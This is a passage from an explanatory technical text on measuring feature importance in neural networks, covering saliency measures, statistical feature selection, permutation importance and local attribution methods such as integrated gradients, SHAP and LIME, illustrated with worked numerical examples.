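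Steppe recommended neither shortcut, because both needed extra assumptions and neither performed better than the simpler measures. On the infrared data, the two shortcuts gave six of the nine features the same rank, but their rankings differed markedly from those of the derivative-based and weight-based measures. Both shortcuts ranked the same feature first and the same feature last. The top feature scored 10 times as high as the bottom one on Mozer and Smolensky's measure, and 60 times as high on Le Cun's. The derivative-based measures put these two features close together and in the opposite order. This disagreement is weak evidence against the shortcuts, because a feature can change the outputs without reducing the error. A better test would have compared each shortcut with the actual rise in error after removing each feature.

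### Removing features and hidden nodes by a statistical test

Steppe, Bauer and Steven Rogers published a procedure in 1996 that does remove features and retrain. It treats the network as a nonlinear regression and uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether a smaller network fits significantly worse:

L = [(SSE_small − SSE_large) / q] / [SSE_large / (P − s)]

SSE is the sum of squared errors, q is the number of weights removed, s is the number of weights in the larger network, and P is the number of cases. The analyst accepts the smaller network if L is below the cutoff from an F distribution.

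Steppe's dissertation describes how to remove features and hidden nodes step by step. The analyst starts with all the features and more hidden nodes than necessary, trains several networks and keeps the one with the lowest error. The analyst then removes hidden nodes one at a time until the test rejects a removal. Next, the analyst retrains without each feature in turn and tests whether the feature whose absence raises the error least can be removed. If the test accepts its removal, the analyst checks whether another hidden node can also be removed, then continues with the remaining features. The analyst removes hidden nodes along with features because surplus nodes make redundant features harder to detect.

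On the infrared data, Steppe started with nine features and eight hidden nodes and trained five networks at each comparison. Steppe first removed the bright pixel ratio, although it had the third-highest derivative-based saliency. Its removal raised the error from 16.14 to 16.55, and L was 2.07, just below the cutoff of 2.10. The test rejected removing any more features, but Steppe continued until six were left. Networks with these six misclassified 5.23% of cases on average, compared with 6.96% for networks with the six most salient features. Steppe attributed the advantage to the retraining, which takes account of how features work together. However, the comparison favours the selected features because it used the same 550 cases as the selection.

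The results also depend heavily on chance in training. After removing the bright pixel ratio, Steppe reduced the hidden nodes from six to five, and the lowest error fell from 16.55 to 14.55. A larger network can reproduce a smaller one by setting some weights to zero, so its lowest possible error can't be higher. The five runs with six nodes had therefore missed the best solution by at least 2.0, about five times the rise in error that Steppe used to decide whether to remove the bright pixel ratio. On the projectile data, Steppe ran the hidden-node selection ten times, starting from eight nodes. It ended with eight nodes twice, seven four times and six four times. Steppe also acknowledged that L only approximately follows an F distribution, because the errors of a neural network are not generally normal.

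McInerney and Burke (2024), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, use a similar search with a different criterion. They choose the network with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + log(P) × number of parameters

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second penalises complexity. Their algorithm selects the number of hidden nodes, then drops inputs, and finally alternates between small changes to each layer. In this last phase it can restore an input it dropped earlier, which Steppe's procedure can't do.

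If the errors are normal, removing a feature lowers the BIC when

P × log(SSE_small / SSE_large) < number of hidden nodes × log(P)

For the bright pixel ratio, the left side is 14 and the right side is 38, so the BIC would also have removed it. For the next feature, compactness, the two sides are 88 and 32, so the BIC would have kept it, as the F test did. The BIC is generally stricter than the F test. With 550 cases, it requires each weight to improve the fit about three times as much as the F test requires, and this requirement rises with the number of cases. A test at the 5% level keeps an irrelevant feature about one time in 20, however much data there is.

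McInerney and Burke found that choosing a model by BIC was more likely to recover the true model than choosing by error on new cases, with little loss in predictive accuracy. Their method still requires training from many random starting points and, like Steppe's procedure, isn't guaranteed to find the best fit.

### Whether to retrain before each measurement

Retraining without each feature takes a lot of computation. An analyst who starts with 15 features and removes one at a time must train 120 networks if they retrain for every candidate for removal, compared with 15 if they score the features in a single trained network at each step.

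Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested whether retraining the network before scoring a feature is worth the extra work. They had reviewed more than 60 papers on feature selection with neural networks and found that few reported a significant gain in accuracy. Only seven described methods that retrained the network before scoring. In their own experiments, they scored each feature by the squared error on validation cases after removing it, using either the existing network or a retrained one. They averaged each score over 100 training runs.

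On an exclusive-or problem with 11 added variables, retraining made no difference. On a much harder problem, in which the two classes form interlocking spirals and 13 of the 15 variables are unnecessary, only the versions with retraining performed well. The same was true on most of the standard data sets tested.

The failure occurred because the networks trained on the spirals fitted the training data perfectly by using all 15 variables, including the noise. Removing any variable without retraining therefore caused large errors, so the variables that mattered did not stand out and the choice of which one to drop was close to random. Romero and Sopena also compared stopping at the lowest validation error with training until the training error reached a minimum, and neither was consistently better. Overtraining may help because it forces the network to use irrelevant variables heavily, which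 makes their harm easier to see once they are removed.

These results concern the choice of inputs for a new network. The scores computed without retraining correctly showed that the networks they came from depended on the noise. An analyst explaining an existing network would want to know about that dependence, which retraining would hide.

### Predictions for impossible cases

Scrambling leaves the network unchanged, but it can create cases that could never occur. In the infrared data, an object whose mean contrast (a ratio) is above 1 must have a positive difference of means. Shuffling either column produces objects that are brighter than their background by one measurement and darker by the other.

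In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; later version with Siyu Zhou) argue that permutation importance is misleading because shuffling a feature can create combinations of inputs that don't occur in the data. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling one of them makes the analyst evaluate predictions for pregnant men. The data contain no such cases, so the predictions depend on how the model extrapolates.

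Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on simulated data with ten features and a linear outcome, so they knew each feature's true coefficient. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks now ranked these two above three others with the same coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

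The bias therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. A random forest predicts by averaging training cases in the same region. Where none are nearby, it averages distant ones, which can make even an irrelevant feature appear to change the prediction. Neural networks trained on the same problem, by contrast, make similar predictions where there are data but diverge where there are none, and these erratic predictions raise the error after shuffling. More data removed the bias when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

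One response is to draw the new value from the feature's distribution given the case's other features. This is called conditional permutation importance, and only the draw differs from the earlier formula. For example, the draw might change a pregnant woman's status to not pregnant, but it would never change a man's status to pregnant. Another response is to retrain the model, either without the feature or with a shuffled copy in its place. The shuffled copy keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the original and retrained models easier to compare statistically.

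In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, these alternatives all gave about the same ranking and lowered the scores of the two correlated features, because each can partly replace the other. For normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, 19% of one feature's variance remains once the other is known, so in a linear model its conditional importance is 19% of its ordinary permutation importance. A low score may therefore mean a feature has a substitute, and Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together as a check.

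Retraining the model after permuting a feature can change practical conclusions. When Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but low after permuting and retraining. An analyst who kept only the top features by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year ranked higher than temperature after retraining.

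How well conditional permutation works depends on the estimate of the conditional distribution, which is rarely known outside simulations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose two ways to restrict the permutations, one based on conditional importance and one on knockoffs made after transforming the features to normal distributions. Their theoretical and numerical results show that these methods reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

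### Confidence intervals for lost accuracy

A removal-based score from one test set is an estimate. An interval around it may describe the trained models, in which case it covers only the uncertainty from testing them on a limited number of cases. It may instead describe how much any predictor could gain from the feature in the population.

*xplainfi* (2026), an R package, calculates intervals for leave-out importance with the method of Lei and colleagues. Its worked example trains one forest with all the features and another for each feature left out, then compares their errors on held-out cases. The intervals apply to these trained models and don't include the variation between training runs, which was large enough to affect decisions in Steppe's experiments.

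In the same example, the first feature has an importance of 0.753, but its interval runs from 1.05 to 1.29 and so excludes that value. The interval is valid, but it comes from a Wilcoxon test and is for the pseudomedian, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of case-by-case differences, rather than for the reported importance. When the distribution of the differences is strongly skewed, the pseudomedian can be far from other summaries such as the plain median.

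*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds leave-out inference into an ensemble of many small models, each trained on a random "minipatch" of cases and features. Some of the models have never used a given feature, so comparing predictions with and without it requires no further training. The result again measures the feature's importance to the ensemble, which might use it poorly even if a better model could gain a lot from it.

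Brian Williamson and colleagues instead defined importance for the population, as the difference in accuracy between the best possible predictor with all the features and the best possible one without the feature being assessed. Their confidence intervals for this difference are valid only if the trained models approach those ideal predictors quickly enough as the data grow. An irrelevant feature needs separate treatment, because its true importance is exactly zero and the usual formula for the interval is not valid at zero.

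An analyst who only needs to know whether a feature adds information can use a statistical test instead. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) tests whether the outcome is independent of a feature in the population, given the other features. The test works with any model and its guarantees hold for finite samples, but a rejection shows only that the feature carries some extra information, not how much accuracy it adds.

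## Dividing a single decision among its features

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how that decision was made, clear enough for them to understand and challenge it. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems.

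An attribution divides one prediction among the features of that case. A global score can't explain a single decision, because income might be the most important feature across all customers and still have had nothing to do with one customer's refusal.

### The derivative at one case

The simplest local score was already part of the classical measures. Known-data saliency averages the absolute derivatives of the outputs over the training cases. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the derivative and dropped the average. For one image and one class c, they computed

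saliency of pixel i = |∂S_c/∂xᵢ|, evaluated at that image

S_c is the network's score for the class before the softmax layer turns the scores into probabilities. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, so they took the largest of the three derivatives.

They justified the map by approximating the network near the image with a linear model, whose coefficients are these derivatives. The pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score most. David Baehrens and colleagues had already used derivatives this way in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), but kept the signs, which show whether raising a feature makes the class more or less likely.

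Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the salient pixels lay on the object by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their network had learned only from class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had also trained on the objects' locations. The maps therefore contain information about the object's location. This is only indirect evidence that they are good explanations, because a network may also rely on the background, and a map that correctly showed this would do worse in the contest.

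Using the derivative at a single case has a serious weakness called saturation. At *a* = *b* = 1, the output of the small model, sigmoid(4a + b − 2), is 0.95, and the derivative with respect to *a* is 0.18. Multiplying the weights and the bias by three gives a more confident model:

output = sigmoid(12a + 3b − 6)

This model's output at the same point is 0.9999. Changing *a* to 0 would lower it to 0.05, so the model's confidence depends almost entirely on *a*. But the derivative with respect to *a* is only 0.0015, about 120 times smaller than before, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Small changes in a feature therefore affect the output less when that feature has already pushed it close to 0 or 1.

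In this model, an analyst could avoid the problem by taking the derivative of the sum that enters the sigmoid, which is 12 everywhere. That doesn't help when nodes inside the network saturate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. An average over many cases will usually include some where the output is still changing, but an explanation of one decision is based on only one case.

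### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid saturation by measuring the whole change from a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, and adds up the derivatives along the way:

integrated gradient of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

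As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the case. During each small step, each feature contributes its slope times the distance it moves, and these contributions sum to the change in the output. Adding up the steps gives the total change, so the attributions must sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

In the small model with baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0.119 to 0.953 at (1, 1), an increase of 0.833. Along the straight line between these two points, *a* and *b* are equal and the slope for *a* is always four times the slope for *b*. Therefore *a* receives four-fifths of the rise, 0.667, and *b* receives 0.167. The sum includes the steep part in the middle of the line, so the flat stretch at the end no longer matters.

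In a real network, the analyst replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Five steps in the small model give 0.635 and 0.159, which add up to 0.793, about 5% too low. Because the attributions should sum to the known change in output, the analyst can detect this error and add more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps.

They also required that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Integrated gradients meet this requirement because derivatives depend only on the function the network computes. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, also measure changes from a reference, but pass them back through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks with identical outputs for which these methods gave different attributions. Weight-based saliency can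 also differ between networks with identical outputs.

Attributions can help researchers debug a network. In one network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to a design flaw that prevented the network from properly combining information about atoms and their bonds. In another network, which predicts what type of answer a question calls for, attributions showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question was yes-or-no.

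### Shapley values and SHAP

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the case. If *a* changes first in the small model, it raises the output by 0.762, and *b* then adds 0.072. If *b* changes first, it adds 0.150, and *a* then adds 0.684. Both divisions sum to 0.833, but each depends on an arbitrary order. Averaging each feature's contribution over all orders gives its Shapley value, which is 0.723 for *a* and 0.111 for *b*. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

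With d features, the formula is the same as for SAGE values, except that v(S) is the model's output for one case when only the features in subset S have their actual values.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They considered every method that explains a prediction as a constant plus one contribution for each feature that is present. They asked for three properties:

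- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the contributions add up to the model's output for the case.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case contributes nothing.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

They proved that, once an analyst has decided how to represent absent features, only Shapley values have all three properties.

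Sundararajan and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem for a different method. They show that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two features with the same role and the same values. But they add that Shapley values satisfy the same requirements if averaging over several paths is allowed, so the theorem excludes Shapley values only because it is restricted to single paths.

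Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each feature, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. They say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

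With a single baseline, Shapley values for two features depend only on the model's outputs at the four corners of the square, while integrated gradients depend only on its slopes along the diagonal. In the small model, the Shapley calculation changes *b* only while *a* is at 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is fairly flat. The diagonal passes through the steep middle, so *b* gets 0.167 from integrated gradients but only 0.111 from Shapley values. If another model had the same outputs at the corners but different slopes between them, its Shapley values would be the same but its integrated gradients could differ, which would violate consistency.

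In practice, the choice of method often depends on how much computation each one needs. An exact Shapley value requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. For most other models, analysts estimate the values from a sample of subsets. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients need. Many of the intermediate images also mix the case and the baseline in ways that look unlike anything in the training data.

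### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted an explanation that was short enough for a person to understand and that matched the model's behaviour near the case being explained. They call the second property local fidelity. Their method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".

LIME first describes the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many variants of the case by switching off random parts, runs the model on each variant, and fits a linear formula g to the results by minimising

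Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The weight π(z) is larger for variants closer to the case. The analyst chooses K, the maximum number of parts the formula may use. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model.

In the small model, "off" can mean 0, which gives four variants of (1, 1), including the case itself. Suppose the case has weight 1 and each feature switched off multiplies the weight by 0.37, which is LIME's usual exponential weighting with a width of 1. The fitted coefficients are 0.705 for *a* and 0.093 for *b*. They add up to 0.797 rather than the full rise of 0.833, because LIME fits the coefficients to the whole neighbourhood and doesn't require them to add up to the rise.

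The result depends on the width. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the coefficients approach 0.684 and 0.072, the effects of switching off one feature at a time. With a very wide one, they approach the Shapley values, although this happens only because there are two features. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that give Shapley values for any number of features:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [(d choose m) × m × (d − m)]

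Here m is the number of features left on. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the formula to be exact at the case and at the baseline. The contributions therefore add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. The weight is also large when nearly all the features are off, so unlike LIME's weights, these don't favour variants close to the case.

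Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right for 94% of held-out messages. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and shared this pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

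LIME can't give a faithful explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case, or if the parts it switches off are unsuitable. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". No patch of the image is responsible for the label, so switching patches off won't explain it. The random choice of variants also adds uncertainty, which is one reason *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against taking LIME's coefficients at face value.

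Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that LIME may not avoid the saturation problem if all the variants lie on the flat part of the output. It avoids the problem in the small model because switching a feature off is a large step, but small random changes to *a* and *b* around (1, 1) would give much the same result as the derivative.

All three methods average changes in the output and differ in which changes they include and how they weight them. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, writes them in a common form:

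attribution to feature i = ∫ w(q) Δᵢ(q) dq

Δᵢ(q) is the change due to feature i in situation q, and w(q) is the weight of that situation. The situations are subsets of features for Shapley values and points on the line for integrated gradients. The methods share a form but aren't interchangeable. Fanale also combines the two kinds of averaging in a new method, which loses completeness. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the new method's exact attributions would add up to only half of the change in output.

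### A feature at its baseline

The values at (1, 1) differ between methods, but they all put *a* well ahead of *b*. At (0, 1) there is a more basic difference:

| Method (baseline (0, 0) where needed) | *a* at (1, 1) | *b* at (1, 1) | *a* at (0, 1) | *b* at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.181 | 0.045 | 0.786 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Shapley values | 0.723 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.150 |
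| LIME, width 1 | 0.705 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.150 |

The output at (0, 1) is 0.269, which is 0.150 above the baseline output. Only *b* differs from the baseline, so *b* must account for the whole difference and *a* for none of it. Yet the derivative with respect to *a* is 0.786, four times the derivative with respect to *b*.

Suppose the output is a lender's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender refuses an applicant at (0, 1). If the applicant asks why the estimate is higher than for someone at (0, 0), the answer is *b*. If the applicant asks which feature to improve, the answer is *a*, because a small increase in *a* raises the estimate four times as much as the same increase in *b*. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a refused applicant is unlikely to ask the first question.

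Changing only the baseline makes the attribution more useful to this applicant. Compared with someone at (1, 1), whose estimate is 0.953, the applicant's estimate is 0.684 lower. Only *a* differs between the two, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign the whole shortfall to *a*.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero and the input contains no signal, such as a black image. The second condition is needed because someone can alter a picture almost invisibly so that a network scores it zero for some class. If such a picture were the baseline, the attribution would partly reflect the picture's own content.

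With a black image as the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel never receives any credit, even if the network recognises an object because it is black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of these methods, considers a baseline of all zeros almost always wrong for images and prefers a blurred or average image. But a blurred image may still show roughly what the object is, so it doesn't represent the complete absence of signal that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted.

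Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed how much attributions can depend on a baseline of zero. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, changing only the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks made the same prediction for every digit, and their derivatives were identical. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different attributions for the two networks, as did a common shortcut, multiplying the derivative by the pixel's value.

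The same thing happens in the small model if an analyst records *a* as a′ = a − 1 and rewrites the model as sigmoid(4a′ + b + 2). The case (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), *a* now receives 0 instead of 0.667, and *b* receives 0.072.

One defence is that the baseline should have moved with the data. The point (0, 0) in the new coding was (1, 0) in the old one, so the analyst has compared the case with a different reference. Moving the baseline to (−1, 0) restores the original attributions. Kindermans and colleagues also got matching attributions for the digits when they used the smallest pixel value in the data as the baseline, because that value is black in both codings.

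They then made this baseline fail too, by adding a checkered pattern to every image. The biases again compensated for the change, but the pattern appeared in the attributions because a black image now has checks on it and a uniform baseline no longer matches it. Adding the checks to the baseline would have solved the problem, but an analyst can only do this if they know how the data was prepared.

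Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy. Subtracting each pixel's average removes any constant shift, including the checks, because the average shifts by the same amount. A baseline of zero then stands for the average image, however the pixels were originally coded. They warn that normalising does not protect against other transformations.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. This answers the mathematical objection well. But many programs use zero by default, so an analyst may choose a baseline without realising it. The person who receives the explanation is even less likely to know which baseline was used.

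Another option is to average over many baselines drawn from the data. A method called expected gradients does this for integrated gradients, and SHAP usually does it for Shapley values. If *a* and *b* are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the small model's average output is 0.594. Relative to this average, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.298 and 0.061. At (0, 1), they are −0.411 for *a* and 0.086 for *b*, so *a* goes from having no effect to being the main reason for a low output. This kind of explanation suits an applicant who wants to know why their estimate is lower than most people's.

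### What it means for a feature to be absent

When features are correlated, v(S) can depend on how the average over the data is taken. To find v(S) for a subset that contains *b* but not *a*, an analyst must fill in values of *a*. The interventional approach draws them from the whole data set, while the conditional approach draws them only from cases with the same value of *b*. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional approach, but their main approximations assume that the features are independent, which leads to the interventional approach.

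Suppose that *a* and *b* are always equal in the data and spread evenly between 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are 0.303 for *a* and 0.065 for *b*. The conditional values are 0.184 for each feature, because knowing either one is enough to know the other. The interventional values reflect how strongly the model uses each feature, while the conditional values reflect how much each feature indicates about the output.

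Researchers disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Dominik Janzing and colleagues, who favour the interventional approach because the conditional one confuses association with causation. It also cites Kjersti Aas and colleagues, who object that the interventional approach runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, the same problem that Hooker and Mentch found with permutation importance. For someone who wants to know what a lender's model did with their data, the interventional values seem more relevant, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the unusual combinations, because the conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

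### What a report of an attribution must state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* turns these choices into a checklist of ten items. The first seven describe the calculation: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the meaning of absence, the path or the sampling of subsets, the properties that the method satisfies, and the approximation error. The small model shows how much some of them matter. The table takes the integrated gradients at (1, 1) and changes one choice at a time:

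| What to state | Choice behind 0.667 and 0.167 | Values for *a* and *b* under another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Output | After the sigmoid | 4 and 1 for the sum entering the sigmoid |
| Baseline | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 with baseline (1, 1) |
| Path | Straight line | 0.762 and 0.072 if *a* changes first |
| Approximation | Exact integral | 0.635 and 0.159 with five steps |

The last three items concern evidence. A report should include the result of a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when random numbers replace the network's weights, and a measure of how well the attributions match the model's behaviour or how stable they are. It should also name the known problems that apply. In the taxonomy's example, a credit model with 14 features, income and the ratio of debt to income have a correlation of 0.71. The report has to mention this because it affects how interventional Shapley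 values divide the credit between them.

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would let another analyst reproduce an attribution and see which comparison it makes. It doesn't require anyone to justify that comparison, so a lender could follow it fully and still explain a refusal using a baseline that is of no use to the applicant.

### From single decisions to a global ranking

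An analyst who has attributions for every case can rank the features by averaging the absolute values of their attributions. Over the four corners of the square, with baseline (0, 0), the averages for *a* and *b* are 0.357 and 0.079 with integrated gradients, and 0.371 and 0.065 with Shapley values. The ratios of *a* to *b* are 4.5 and 5.7, compared with 4 for the derivatives.

The analyst still has the individual values, which a purely global measure does not provide. A plot of them shows whether a feature has a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. The analyst can also average over any group, such as all refused applicants. If the attributions are complete and keep their signs, the group's average attributions add up to the model's average output for the group minus its output at the baseline. In the example of the four corners, both pairs of averages add up to 0.436, which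 is the average output of 0.555 minus the baseline output of 0.119.

Taking absolute values generally destroys this property, but averaging signed values over a whole data set can be useless. If the reference is the average output over the same data and the features are independent, each feature's signed Shapley values average exactly zero, because the positive values cancel the negative ones.

The ranking also depends on how often each feature differs from its baseline. Suppose that 95% of cases are at (0, 1) and 5% are at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), the average integrated gradients are 0.033 for *a* and 0.151 for *b*, so *b* ranks first. The average derivatives are 0.756 for *a* and 0.189 for *b*, which puts *a* first. The feature *b* accounts for more of the model's outputs relative to the baseline because *a* is rarely present. But an analyst who concluded that the model is insensitive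 to *a* would be badly wrong about the 95% of cases at (0, 1).

Averaging attributions also doesn't show whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate. SAGE values measure this, but computing them requires the right answer for every case.

Ribeiro and colleagues' method SP-LIME gives a global view of a model by selecting a few cases whose local explanations together represent it with little repetition. An analyst then reads those explanations one by one. This can reveal differences that an average hides, such as a feature that counts in favour of one applicant and against another, but a few cases can't show how common each pattern is.

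## Whether different measures give the same ranking

If every measure ranked the features in the same order, an analyst could use whichever was quickest to compute. Steppe checked this by computing nine measures in the same networks for the infrared data. Later researchers compared attribution methods in a similar way and found much less agreement.

### The infrared rankings

Steppe trained 30 networks with four hidden nodes on the nine infrared features, without the added noise columns. Each network had new starting weights and a new random split of the 550 cases. The networks misclassified an average of 3.3% of their training cases and 9.4% of their training-test cases, and all 30 met the required error rate.

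The derivative-based and weight-based measures put similar sets of features near the top and bottom of their rankings, although the ratio of the top feature's score to the bottom feature's was smaller with weights (between 3.2 and 3.5, compared with about 4.5 with derivatives). The two shortcuts for estimating lost accuracy, Mozer and Smolensky's relevance and Le Cun's second-derivative measure, ranked the features in a markedly different order.

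Some of the agreement between measures follows from how they are defined. With two classes, error-based saliency is exactly half of known-data saliency, so both rank the features identically. The three weight-based measures all summarise the same four weights for each feature. The agreement between derivatives and weights is more informative, because a feature's weights limit how large its derivatives can be but don't determine them.

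Steppe also used factor analysis to see which measures rise and fall together from one network to the next. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many quantities by a few underlying factors. For each feature, the data were its scores on the nine measures in the 30 networks. Before rotation, a single factor accounted for 70 to 94% of the variance. Steppe then rotated the factors, which makes each measure depend mainly on one of them, and found two groups. Known-data saliency, error-based saliency and both shortcuts were in one group, and the random-data measure and the three weight-based measures were in the other. Ruck's pseudo-data measure changed groups from feature to feature.

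Steppe suggested that the first group belongs together because all four measures use only the known data points. The group can include measures that rank features very differently because factor analysis compares how measures vary across networks, not across features. For example, Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Suppose that one feature has a slope of 1.5 and values near 0.2, while another has a slope of 1.2 and values near 0.8. Known-data saliency ranks the first feature higher, but the shortcut ranks the second higher, at about 0.96 against 0.30. In a network with slopes 10% steeper, both measures rise by 10% for both features. The two measures are then perfectly correlated across networks but still rank the features in opposite orders.

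### Removing the lowest-ranked features

Steppe then removed the features one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and retrained the networks after each removal. Whichever measure was used to rank the features, Steppe could remove one to three of them with little or no loss of accuracy. When more were removed, the error varied greatly between measures. Steppe concluded that all the measures can identify expendable features.

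This is much weaker than agreement on which features matter. Even the two shortcuts passed the test, although their rankings differed markedly from the rest. The infrared features overlap, so several different sets of three may be expendable, and two measures can both pass while ranking different features last. The test also starts at the bottom of each ranking, and two measures that agree on the last three features could still put the other six in any of 720 orders.

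A feature can also be expendable even if its saliency is not low. The stepwise selection described earlier removed the features that Steppe had ranked third, sixth and eighth by known-data saliency, and the six features it kept did better than the six most salient ones. Removing features at random for comparison would have shown how easy the test is to pass.

The results diverged after the third removal because the rankings came from networks that had all nine features. Once a feature is gone, a retrained network relies more on whatever can replace it. For example, suppose that a model computes

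c₁ + c₂ + 1.5d

where c₁ and c₂ are identical copies of one feature, d is independent of them, and all three have the same variance. The derivatives rank d first, with 1.5 against 1 for each copy. If the analyst removes c₁ and retrains, the model becomes 2c₂ + 1.5d, so c₂ moves from joint last to first. An analyst who keeps to the original ranking will remove c₂ next and lose 64% of the variation in the outcome. Computing the ranking again would lead them to remove d instead, which loses only 36%.

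*Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons* (Egmont-Petersen, Talmon and colleagues, 1998) proved a related result for its own measures of a feature's contribution to a classifier's performance. Each measure gives a lower limit on the accuracy the classifier can reach when rebuilt without the feature. The rebuilt classifier may therefore do much better than this limit, as it does here when it uses c₂ in place of c₁.

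### Disagreement about single predictions

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores.

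Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement. Four of them look only at the top k features of each explanation. The other two compare the order of any set of features the analyst chooses. Suppose that two methods explain a loan decision. One ranks the features as income, debt, age, savings, and the other as income, debt, savings, age. They agree on every sign except that of debt. With k = 3, the scores are:

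| Measure | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 |
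| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

They compared six attribution methods. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. The other four use derivatives: the plain derivative, SmoothGrad (the average derivative over noisy copies of the case), the derivative multiplied by the feature's value, and integrated gradients.

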